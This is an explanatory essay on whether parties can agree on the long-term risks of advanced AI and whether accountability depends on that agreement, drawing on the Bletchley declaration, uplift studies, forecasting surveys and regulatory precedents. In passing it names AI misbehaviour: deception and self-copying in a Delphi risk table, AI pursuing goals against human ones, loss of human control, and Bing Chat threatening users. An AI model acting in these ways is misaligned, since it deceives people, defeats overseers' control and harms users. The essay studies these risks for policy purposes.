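# Can governments, companies and researchers agree on the long-term risks of advanced AI, and does accountability depend on it?

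## What a shared account of AI risk would contain

Advanced AI systems are general-purpose models that write, program, plan and increasingly act through other software. Governments, the companies that build these models and outside researchers all publish assessments of the severe harm that the models or their successors could cause. The assessments cover mostly the same risks, namely weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and concentration of power. They differ in what they count as a catastrophe, how they gather evidence and how much concern they express. Since an international summit in November 2023, policymakers have been trying to agree on a common description of these risks. It is still unclear whether they can, and whether anyone can hold a developer or a government to account without one.

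### The Bletchley mandate

The UK government convened that summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya, backed a joint declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined almost a year later. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories named deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control as two sources of danger at the "frontier", meaning the most capable models. They accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

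Under their agenda, the countries would identify risks of shared concern, build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, and maintain that understanding as capabilities grew. Each country would also write its own risk-based policies, and the signatories acknowledged that these might differ. They said developers of the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring those systems were safe, including by testing them, and encouraged developers to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

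The signatories gave no probability for these risks, no size of harm and no point at which a developer would have to stop. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) nonetheless described the declaration as recognising "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". That reading is generous, because the countries agreed that the risks were real enough to study together but still had to build a shared understanding of them. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met leaders from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and other firms to discuss joint work on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

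### Who assesses the risk

Developers produce the most detailed documents. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A *system card* accompanies a new model and reports the tests and the company's judgement of the risk. Some firms also publish longer risk reports. One from Anthropic treats novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat and covers the models' capabilities, the safeguards and an overall assessment. Developers have the best access to their own systems, but they also have the strongest commercial interest in reaching reassuring conclusions.

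Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models themselves and build tools for others to use. International panels mostly synthesise other people's findings, as in the best known example, the *International AI Safety Report*. Academics run experiments and surveys. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study. In this kind of survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own.

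Civil-society groups that compare developers depend on what the developers choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute looked for controlled trials of whether a model helps people plan a biological weapon, and found one among seven companies (*Human uplift trials*, 2025). In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan, with or without its model.

### Five questions

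A *shared account*, as the term is used here, is a description of a risk that several parties accept. A complete one would answer five questions:

1. Which harms are at issue?
2. By what mechanism would they come about?
3. How likely are they?
4. What counts as evidence?
5. Who must act, and at what point?

The Bletchley signatories answered the questions of harm and mechanism in outline. They did not address likelihood, made gathering evidence a future goal, and largely left each country to decide when to act. A partial account can still be useful, but anyone who reports "consensus on AI risk" ought to say which questions it covers.

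The familiar division into near-term and long-term risk applies to all five. *Near-term risks* are harms that present systems cause or could cause now, and Saeri and colleagues give privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud as examples. *Long-term risk* covers severe harm from systems more capable than today's and, separately, harm that would build up or last over decades. Long-lasting harm could begin soon. A country could lose its democratic institutions to AI-assisted surveillance within five years and not recover them for generations. More capable systems could also arrive soon, since developers release stronger models every few months. Any forecast therefore needs to state a horizon in years, and the horizons in the literature run from five years to a thousand.

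A shared account could also separate risks by the state of the evidence. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from Homeland Security Newswire, says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own initiative, and so describes the danger as serious but prospective. People who disagree about timing can still accept that description.

### How large a harm counts as catastrophic

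Definitions of "catastrophic" vary. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, contains one. Its text appears as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Saeri and colleagues used another in their survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has used several. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel considered deaths on a global scale. For an earlier *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study by people who disagree, the institute asked about *existential catastrophe*, a more severe outcome.

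| Source | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | None; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| Saeri and colleagues, Delphi study | For example, more than 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in financial loss | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
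| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Deaths, within five years, of over a tenth of the world's population | Forecasts to 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, adversarial collaboration | Human extinction, or a collapse that holds world output below $1 trillion a year or population below 1 million for at least a million years | Beginning before 2100 |

A tenth of humanity is now over 800 million people, so the first and third rows differ by a factor of about 16 million. The financial thresholds are inconsistent too. Saeri and colleagues pair $100 billion with a million deaths, another LEAP question pairs the same amount with 50 deaths, and California's legislators paired $1 billion with 50 casualties. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric's anchors for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, that experts may have focused on whichever anchor was easiest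 to picture, and that small changes in wording could push a risk across the 10% line they use for comparison.

These numbers are choices. An early version of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the threshold at more than 100 people. Legislators had lowered it to 50 by the time of enactment, without any finding that AI was twice as dangerous.

Some apparent disagreement therefore comes from people using different thresholds for harm. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and a 1% to 5% chance, depending on how fast AI progresses, that over a tenth of humanity dies by then. A newspaper could quote either figure as "the risk of an AI disaster". But thresholds do not explain all of the disagreement, because both camps in the adversarial collaboration answered the same question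 with the same definition, and their medians were 20% and 0.12%.

### One risk, taken through the questions

The risk that a language model helps someone make a biological weapon shows how far agreement can go and where it ends. Most participants in the debate agree on the harm, a deliberate outbreak with many deaths. They also agree on the mechanism, which is that a person without training gets a plan, a protocol and advice on failed experiments from the model instead of needing an expert. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much more that person can do with the model than with the internet alone.

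Two teams published measurements of uplift in February 2026, and their results at first seem to conflict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 without.

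People who fear AI-assisted attacks can accurately cite Zhang and colleagues, and doubters can accurately cite Hong and colleagues. The two sides disagree about which kind of evidence bears on a real attack. Tests on a screen leave out manual skill and the weeks of failed attempts. In the laboratory trial, hardly anyone finished in either group, so its main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated a gain of about 1.4 times, with a range that still included no effect.

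The reason for the null result is also disputed. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that text cannot convey. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The trial used models from mid-2025. Better models might change little if the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill, but they could do much better in the same laboratory if wrong advice was a large part of the problem. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) addresses the general problem of how far evaluators' measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

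Experts also interpret the same incidents differently. Anthropic described five cases of biological misuse in September 2026. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson writes that, in a *Science* news report, people with backgrounds in security and public health tended to see danger, while academic scientists tended to play it down. He is not neutral, since he regularly writes against risky virology. He also quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who thought a person could have managed every case he had seen without AI, but that AI put the methods within reach of more people. Eloit's first point would matter legally in California, because SB 53 excludes risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form. His second point describes a danger that remains even when all the information is public.

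A shared account also needs a point at which action is due. Anthropic's policy sets two *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that call for further safeguards. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Outside reviewers, in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion but objected to the support for it. The judgement relied on few experts, only three of them for feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check. The two parties agreed on the harm, the mechanism and even the verdict, but disagreed about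 whether the public had enough reason to believe it.

Views on timing vary more outside the companies. In the Hindustan Times article *Silicon meets DNA*, Sella Nevo of RAND argues that nobody knows how fast the capabilities will advance and that the window for building preventive infrastructure "is open now". *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing countermeasures sufficient. The two positions are compatible with the same estimate of likelihood, but they differ on how much doubt justifies spending money or restricting research.

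### What accountability means

The definition of accountability that best fits this subject comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI developer, the forum might be a regulator, a court, a parliament, an auditor or the public. Consequences range from fines to a blocked decision or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them in every case, but Bovens insists that they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

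This separates accountability from three of its neighbours:

- *Transparency* supplies information without any particular body to scrutinise it. A system card on a company's website is transparency, and it becomes part of accountability once a forum can ask about what the company left out.
- *Responsibility* concerns who ought to deal with a risk. Saeri and colleagues break it down into the capability to address the risk, the obligation to do so, and causal influence, meaning that the harm occurs if the actor fails to act. A developer can be responsible in every one of these senses and answer to nobody.
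- *Liability* is legal exposure to damages or penalties. It is one consequence that a court can attach to conduct, and many forums work without it.

Bovens was writing about European public bodies, and his scheme needs some care when the actor is a private company and the harm has not happened. In his account, actors answer for their conduct after the fact, but after an extinction there would be no forum left to answer to. A forum can, however, judge a developer's risk assessment long before any catastrophe, including whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and reported them honestly.

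He also describes two complications that AI developers share with public agencies. The first is the "problem of many eyes", in which one actor answers to several forums that want different information and apply different criteria. A company faces this when a safety regulator, a court and its customers all question it about the same model. The second is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to work out whom to question.

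*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen on what a forum must do: establish facts, assign causality and responsibility, apply standards to the conduct and the reasons given for it, and have the means to sanction. Establishing facts and causality requires some common ground on evidence and mechanism. Applying standards requires a view of who should have acted and when, but Olsen does not list agreement on the probability of catastrophe among the requirements.

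## Does accountability need prior agreement? Arguments and precedents

Olsen was not writing about AI, and catastrophic risk may be a special case. One could argue that nobody can call a developer to account for the risks it takes until the parties agree on what those risks are. The argument has three premises:

1. A forum can judge conduct only against a standard.
2. A standard for risky conduct presupposes a view of the risk.
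3. A standard built on a view that one party rejects will not bind that party.

If all three hold, accountability has to wait for a shared account.

### Testing the premises

Accountability clearly needs a standard. Without one, a parliamentary committee can express displeasure at a company's executives, but it cannot say what they did wrong. The standard can be vague at first, though. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) points out that legislators have often been able to create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to specify them. A forum can therefore work out part of its standard while it judges.

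Whether a standard presupposes a view of the risk depends on what counts as a view. People who support requiring developers to test whether a model helps novices grow a virus have to accept that the harm would be serious and the mechanism possible, but they don't need to estimate how likely the harm is. Applying a rule against releasing any model with more than a one in a thousand chance of causing a mass-casualty attack does require an estimate. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can still judge as well as anyone whether a developer kept its promises about testing.

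The premise about binding confuses being subject to a rule with being persuaded of its grounds. A motorist who thinks the speed limit is absurd still has to pay the fine. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) examines a larger example, the American presidential election of 2000. The certified margin in Florida was 537 votes out of almost six million, and officials had not counted more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote or too many. An unofficial newspaper recount of those ballots found that either candidate could have won, depending on what counted as a valid vote. The Supreme Court ended the official recounts, and within 36 days of the election the country had a president whom most people accepted, even though there was no agreement on who had received more votes in Florida.

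People accepted that result because they already accepted the court and its rules. The premise is much stronger where no such authority exists, since a state can decline to sign a treaty and a company can drop a voluntary commitment. Opponents inside a country can also stop a rule from being made, or undo it later. Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a different frontier-AI bill, SB 1047. Members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and he vetoed the bill with a similar appeal to evidence, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Disagreement about the risk therefore matters much more when people are making or repealing a rule than when a regulator or court is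 applying one.

### Accepting a rule for different reasons

Sunstein calls the kind of agreement that makes this possible *incompletely theorized*. People settle on an outcome and a modest rationale for it, and leave out their deeper principles. Some supporters of an endangered species law believe in duties to nature, some care about stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that when people disagree about an abstraction, "they move to a level of greater particularity".

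His best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing every federal crime. Some advisers wanted them to rank crimes by the punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted them to choose the sentences that deterred crime best, but nobody had data linking small differences in sentences to crime. The commission gave up on both theories, used average past sentences as its baseline, and gave specific reasons for each departure.

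A duty to report serious AI incidents could win support in the same way. One legislator may fear that humans will lose control of AI while another only wants better data on fraud, and both could support the duty without persuading each other. The Bletchley signatories instead agreed on general principles and left the particulars open. Sunstein observes that this kind of agreement leaves much of the real work to people who were not party to it. Agreement on particulars is more useful to a forum.

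Sunstein concedes that agreement on a rule is "no guarantee of a good outcome", and that the Sentencing Commission may have carried forward the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges. AI regulators have the further problem of having very little past practice to average. Sunstein was also writing mainly about people who disagree over values. People who disagree over probabilities can agree on a rule only if their different estimates support the same action, which can be checked partly by arithmetic.

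Sociologists have found something similar in scientific work. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". They studied a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century, where professional biologists depended on amateur naturalists, trappers and farmers for specimens. The director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to test theories about evolution and habitat. Most of his collectors had no interest in the theories, so he gave them a standard form and strict instructions for recording where and when they had caught each animal, without requiring them to share his aims. Star and Griesemer call such a form a *boundary object*, meaning something flexible enough for each group to use for its own purposes and stable enough for all of them to recognise.

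A system card could work like this, with its developer using it to reassure customers, a regulator to check promises, and an academic to compare models. But the museum's main participants shared the goal of preserving California's nature, and the museum paid those who did not share it. Nobody was using the forms to judge the collectors. Star and Griesemer also count it as an advantage that standard forms remove local uncertainties from the record. For AI risk that would be a serious loss, because a forum needs to know how unsure the testers were.

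### Duties to test, disclose and report

Casper and colleagues base a regulatory programme on a related distinction. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

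They list fifteen objectives, mostly about documentation. Developers would register frontier systems with the government, assess the risks internally, commission an independent assessment, monitor the system after release, and report substantial incidents. They would also have to document their security measures and whether they have any procedure for shutting a system down. Protecting whistleblowers by law and publishing redacted documents would help outsiders check the rest.

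Requiring these documents matters partly because companies have reasons not to write them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opposing lawyer, and cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a case in which internal records of a danger hurt the company. Without a duty to document, a careful firm leaves more evidence for a court to use against it than a careless firm that keeps no records.

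The paper describes all fifteen objectives as "fully risk-agnostic". This is an overstatement, because somebody has to decide which systems are "frontier" and which incidents are "substantial", and both decisions involve a view about what harms matter. But none of the objectives requires estimating the probability of catastrophe, so the description is right on the question that divides people most.

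A more serious objection is that an actor can follow every procedure while the danger grows. For example, a developer could test how much each new model helps with biological weapons and publish accurate scores on time, even as the scores rise with every release. If the law set no substantive limit, the regulator would have a record of the growing danger but no grounds to object.

As a partial answer, Casper and colleagues suggest that courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, which would give each firm a reason to match the best practice in the industry. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025 gave courts that power. Even if one did, the comparison would catch only firms that fall behind their peers. If all the leading firms loosened their safeguards together, the benchmark would loosen too. Casper and colleagues also expect that good information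 will persuade policymakers to act where action is justified. It may, but policymakers would still have to make the substantive decision later. Process rules can hold a developer accountable for its candour and diligence, but holding it accountable for releasing a dangerous model requires someone to decide how much danger is acceptable.

### When the estimate decides

A simple calculation shows where disagreement about probability changes the decision. Suppose there is a probability *p* of losing *L*, and a measure that costs *c* removes a share *r* of that risk. The expected benefit is *r* × *p* × *L*, so the measure is worth taking when

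*p* > *c* / (*rL*)

The right-hand side is a cut-off. People whose estimates fall on the same side of it should make the same choice, however far apart the estimates are. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. If a measure removes a tenth of the risk, they compare as follows:

| Cost of the measure | Cut-off | Someone at 0.12% | Someone at 20% |
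|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% of *L* | 0.05% | Acts | Acts |
| 0.1% of *L* | 1% | Does not act | Acts |
| 3% of *L* | 30% | Does not act | Does not act |

At the lowest cost, the sceptic expects a benefit of 2.4 times the cost and the concerned person expects 400 times the cost, so both accept the measure. More generally, when *r* is 10%, both accept any measure that costs less than 0.012% of *L* and reject any that costs more than 2% of *L*. Between those limits, the choice depends on whose estimate is right.

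Suppose *L* is $1,000 trillion, a little under ten years of world output and surely too low for extinction. The sceptic would then pay up to $120 billion and the concerned person up to $20 trillion. Requirements to test, disclose and report should cost far less than $120 billion. A years-long worldwide halt to frontier development could well cost more than that, and whether to have one does depend on the probability.

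Support for a cheap measure still depends on some agreement that it works. If the sceptic thinks the measure in the first row would remove only 1% of the risk, the cut-off rises to 0.5% and she no longer supports it. The effect of reporting duties is especially hard to estimate because it depends entirely on what people later do with the reports.

Expected-value reasoning also has limits that matter more than usual here. People don't agree on how large a loss to assign to extinction. If the loss counts as unlimited, any probability above zero justifies any finite cost, and the formula no longer helps anyone choose. The cost *c* has to include the benefits that a delay would forgo, and the people who would bear it are often different from those it would protect. The probability *p* may also be too poorly grounded to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in a passage quoted by Casper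 and colleagues, that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it. Someone who half agrees with them might give a range from 0.01% to 5%, which lies on both sides of the 1% cut-off and so doesn't settle the choice.

Some people instead seem to set a limit on tolerable risk, whatever the cost of staying below it. One participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical group said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is well under 1%, so these remarks do not show that the group would support expensive measures. They do suggest that the gap between two people's risk estimates is a poor guide to how much they disagree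 about policy.

### Why discussion may not close the gap

Reasonable people might still converge if they talked for long enough. Robert Aumann (1976) gave some reason to hope so in *Agreeing to Disagree*, where he proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A *prior* is the probability someone assigns before seeing any evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they assign afterwards. Something is *common knowledge* when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

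The proof is short. Ann's information divides the possible states of the world into cells, and she knows only which cell she is in. Bob's information divides the same states into his own cells. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, there is a set of states made up of whole cells for both of them, and each gives a single number throughout it. Each person's average over the set must therefore equal the number they give. Both averages are the probability of the event within that set under their shared prior, so the two numbers must be equal. Ann and Bob need not exchange any evidence. If Ann learns that Bob says 20%, she should consider what he must have seen to reach that number.

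Real disputants do not meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. The two camps of forecasters knew each other's figures and hardly changed their own, and the Forecasting Research Institute's account of their starting points helps to explain why. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. These starting points are close to being different priors, and the theorem does not apply to people whose priors differ.

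*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies several further assumptions that Aumann left implicit in his proof of the theorem. The two people must have common knowledge that they share a particular prior, and that each of them revises it by *conditionalization*, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. But the concerned forecasters gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for prediction, so neither side could assume that the other was handling evidence correctly. The problem is worse between a company and its critics, because the company's published estimate may not be sincere.

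A lasting disagreement therefore does not show that either party is dishonest or foolish, and a legislature that waits for the experts to agree may wait indefinitely.

### Whether more science would help

Sarewitz argues that research can make disputes worse. Nature is complicated enough that each side can find sound facts that suit its interests. Disciplines also carry values, so choosing which kind of expert to consult already favours one outcome. What people call scientific uncertainty is often a lack of coherence between competent bodies of work, and further studies may only increase it. He concludes that people have to bring the underlying conflict of values into the open and settle it politically before science can help much.

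The biological uplift studies of February 2026, which gave each camp a sound result to cite, fit his description well. But his argument assumes an underlying conflict of values, and some evidence suggests that the dispute over existential risk from AI stems mostly from other disagreements. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimists with pessimists. They found 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk and traced each conflict to its roots. About 40% of the roots were disagreements over causes and 26% were over forecasts. Only 11% were over values, less than the share of value claims in the arguments themselves.

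Koçak and colleagues studied the guests of one podcast, an unusual sample. The guests often left their values unstated, although the researchers tried to infer them. The finding also concerns whether AI endangers humanity, not what to do about it. Deciding what to do depends on values, including how bad extinction would be, how much the benefits lost to a delay are worth, and who should bear the burden. Sarewitz is probably more right about AI policy than about AI risk. If so, research on causes could narrow the dispute about the danger while leaving the political dispute largely unchanged.

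### The dispute over evidence-based policy

People disagree about how long to wait for that research. Casper and colleagues think that demands for more evidence often serve to delay regulation, and they point to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, whose defenders called for further study long after there was reason to act. They also think the existing evidence on AI is skewed. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

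Casper and colleagues' main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments pursue "highly committal" policies. They object that its milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them. They add that the article did not disclose five authors' ties to AI companies. Those ties are a reason to read the argument closely, but they do not refute it.

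The argument has considerable merit, since a government that acts too early may impose useless or unnecessary measures. Supporters of evidence-based policy want regulators to ask about *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine, because otherwise a rule may target the wrong thing. If someone could use AI to plan a biological attack, screening the companies that sell the biological materials might protect people better than restricting the model, and would also guard against attackers who don't use AI. These supporters cite the history of tobacco themselves. They still want governments to act, through laws that make major developers disclose their safety practices to the public, incentives for testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

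Those proposals overlap heavily with the fifteen objectives, so the two sides have something close to an incompletely theorized agreement. One side wants the duties because it fears what companies are hiding, and the other because it wants better evidence for later decisions. They disagree mainly about burdensome restrictions, and Casper and colleagues already grant that ignorance can be a reason to hold off on those.

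*If-then* rules, which supporters of evidence-based policy favour, are one way to handle the costly restrictions. The parties agree in advance on what they will do if certain evidence appears, and leave open whether it will. For example, a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% rejects the measure that costs 0.1% of *L*, because the cut-off is 1%. Suppose she sees only a 1% chance of a specified warning sign, such as a model that reliably takes novices through making a virus in a laboratory, and thinks that no catastrophe would come without it. If the sign appears, her estimate becomes 0.12% divided by 1%, or 12%, and she should want the measure. She can therefore agree to the rule today without raising her current estimate.

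This arrangement requires both sides to agree on what counts as evidence of a risk rather than on its probability. They have to accept the warning sign as valid, trust whoever looks for it, and believe that it would come early enough to act on. Someone who expects a catastrophe without warning gains nothing from it.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of governments acting before the science was complete. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted by Casper and colleagues, stress that scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and that this prediction led people to look for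 it. In 1985 a British team reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later researchers were still debating whether chlorine, the solar cycle or shifting air currents had caused it.

Two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 anyway. They agreed to freeze their use of CFCs, then halve it by the end of the 1990s, and to review the science regularly from 1990. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists led by NASA, concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone loss. Within weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties decided to phase out the main CFCs, by 2000 in industrialised countries.

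People who think action need not wait for agreement can fairly cite the first half of this story, when partial agreement was enough for a partial measure. The second half fits their view less well, because the complete phase-out, which was more expensive, came only after the evidence had improved and the panel had settled the cause. This sequence is roughly what we would expect from the cut-off calculation.

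The comparison between ozone and AI fails in several places. The negotiators of 1987 already had laboratory chemistry showing how chlorine destroys ozone, so the open questions were how much ozone would be lost and where. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about the mechanism. CFCs came from a few producers and governments could count them by the tonne, whereas computing power, the nearest equivalent for AI, is a poor proxy for danger. CFC manufacturers could hope to sell substitutes, and no country thought its security depended on having more CFCs than its rivals. Ozone loss was also gradual enough to allow a second treaty decision after the evidence came in, but a fast-moving AI catastrophe might not leave time for one.

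### The reactor safety study

US nuclear officials took the opposite approach and tried to quantify the risk. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and his team had traced how failures of valves, pumps, power supplies and operators could combine into an accident, and had multiplied the probabilities along each path. They put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Their summary compared the danger to the public with that of falling meteorites.

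A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study in 1978. Its members could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They still thought the method was sound and wanted the commission to use it more. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to a partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, which made the study's emphasis on small leaks and human mistakes seem well judged. In 1988 the commission told plant operators to search their own reactors for weaknesses of this kind, and in 1995 it adopted a general policy of using such analysis throughout its regulation.

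Operators answered to the commission throughout, even in the years when nobody trusted the estimated probability of an accident. The rules required backup cooling, containment buildings and trained staff. To write those rules, engineers needed a view of how accidents happen, but they didn't need to agree on how likely accidents were. People kept using the technique after its first headline estimate lost credibility, because even those who disagreed about the total risk could use it to find weak components, such as a valve.

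Three Mile Island also supports the objection to procedure. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the industry had become so preoccupied with meeting regulations that it equated compliance with safety. This happened even though the rules were substantive as well as procedural.

AI developers cannot use the method unchanged. A reactor has a fixed design, and engineers have failure records for many of its parts. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for a model's judgement, which can change with further training or with the wording of a request. People who want to misuse a model will also look for ways to do so that the analysts missed. Regulation may differ just as much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse or suspend a reactor's licence, so utilities had to satisfy it even if they thought the danger was exaggerated. An AI developer in the United States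 needs no comparable licence to train or release a model.

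## How far apart experts' estimates are

There are no failure records for an AI catastrophe, as there are for reactor parts, so estimates of its probability rest on people's judgment. These estimates span almost the whole scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for someone's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, gives 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, about 50% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

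Such numbers are hard to compare because people are often answering different questions. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed reasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). His earlier 50% estimate had no time limit, so the lower figure doesn't show that he had become less worried. News reports can also get the time frame wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate as more than a 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which ends in little more than four years.

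Surveys avoid some of these problems by putting the same question to everyone.

### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues assembled a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. Of these experts, 214 finished all three rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

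These are the panel's average probabilities of catastrophe by late 2030 for five of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

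Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The average was at least 5% for every risk in both scenarios.

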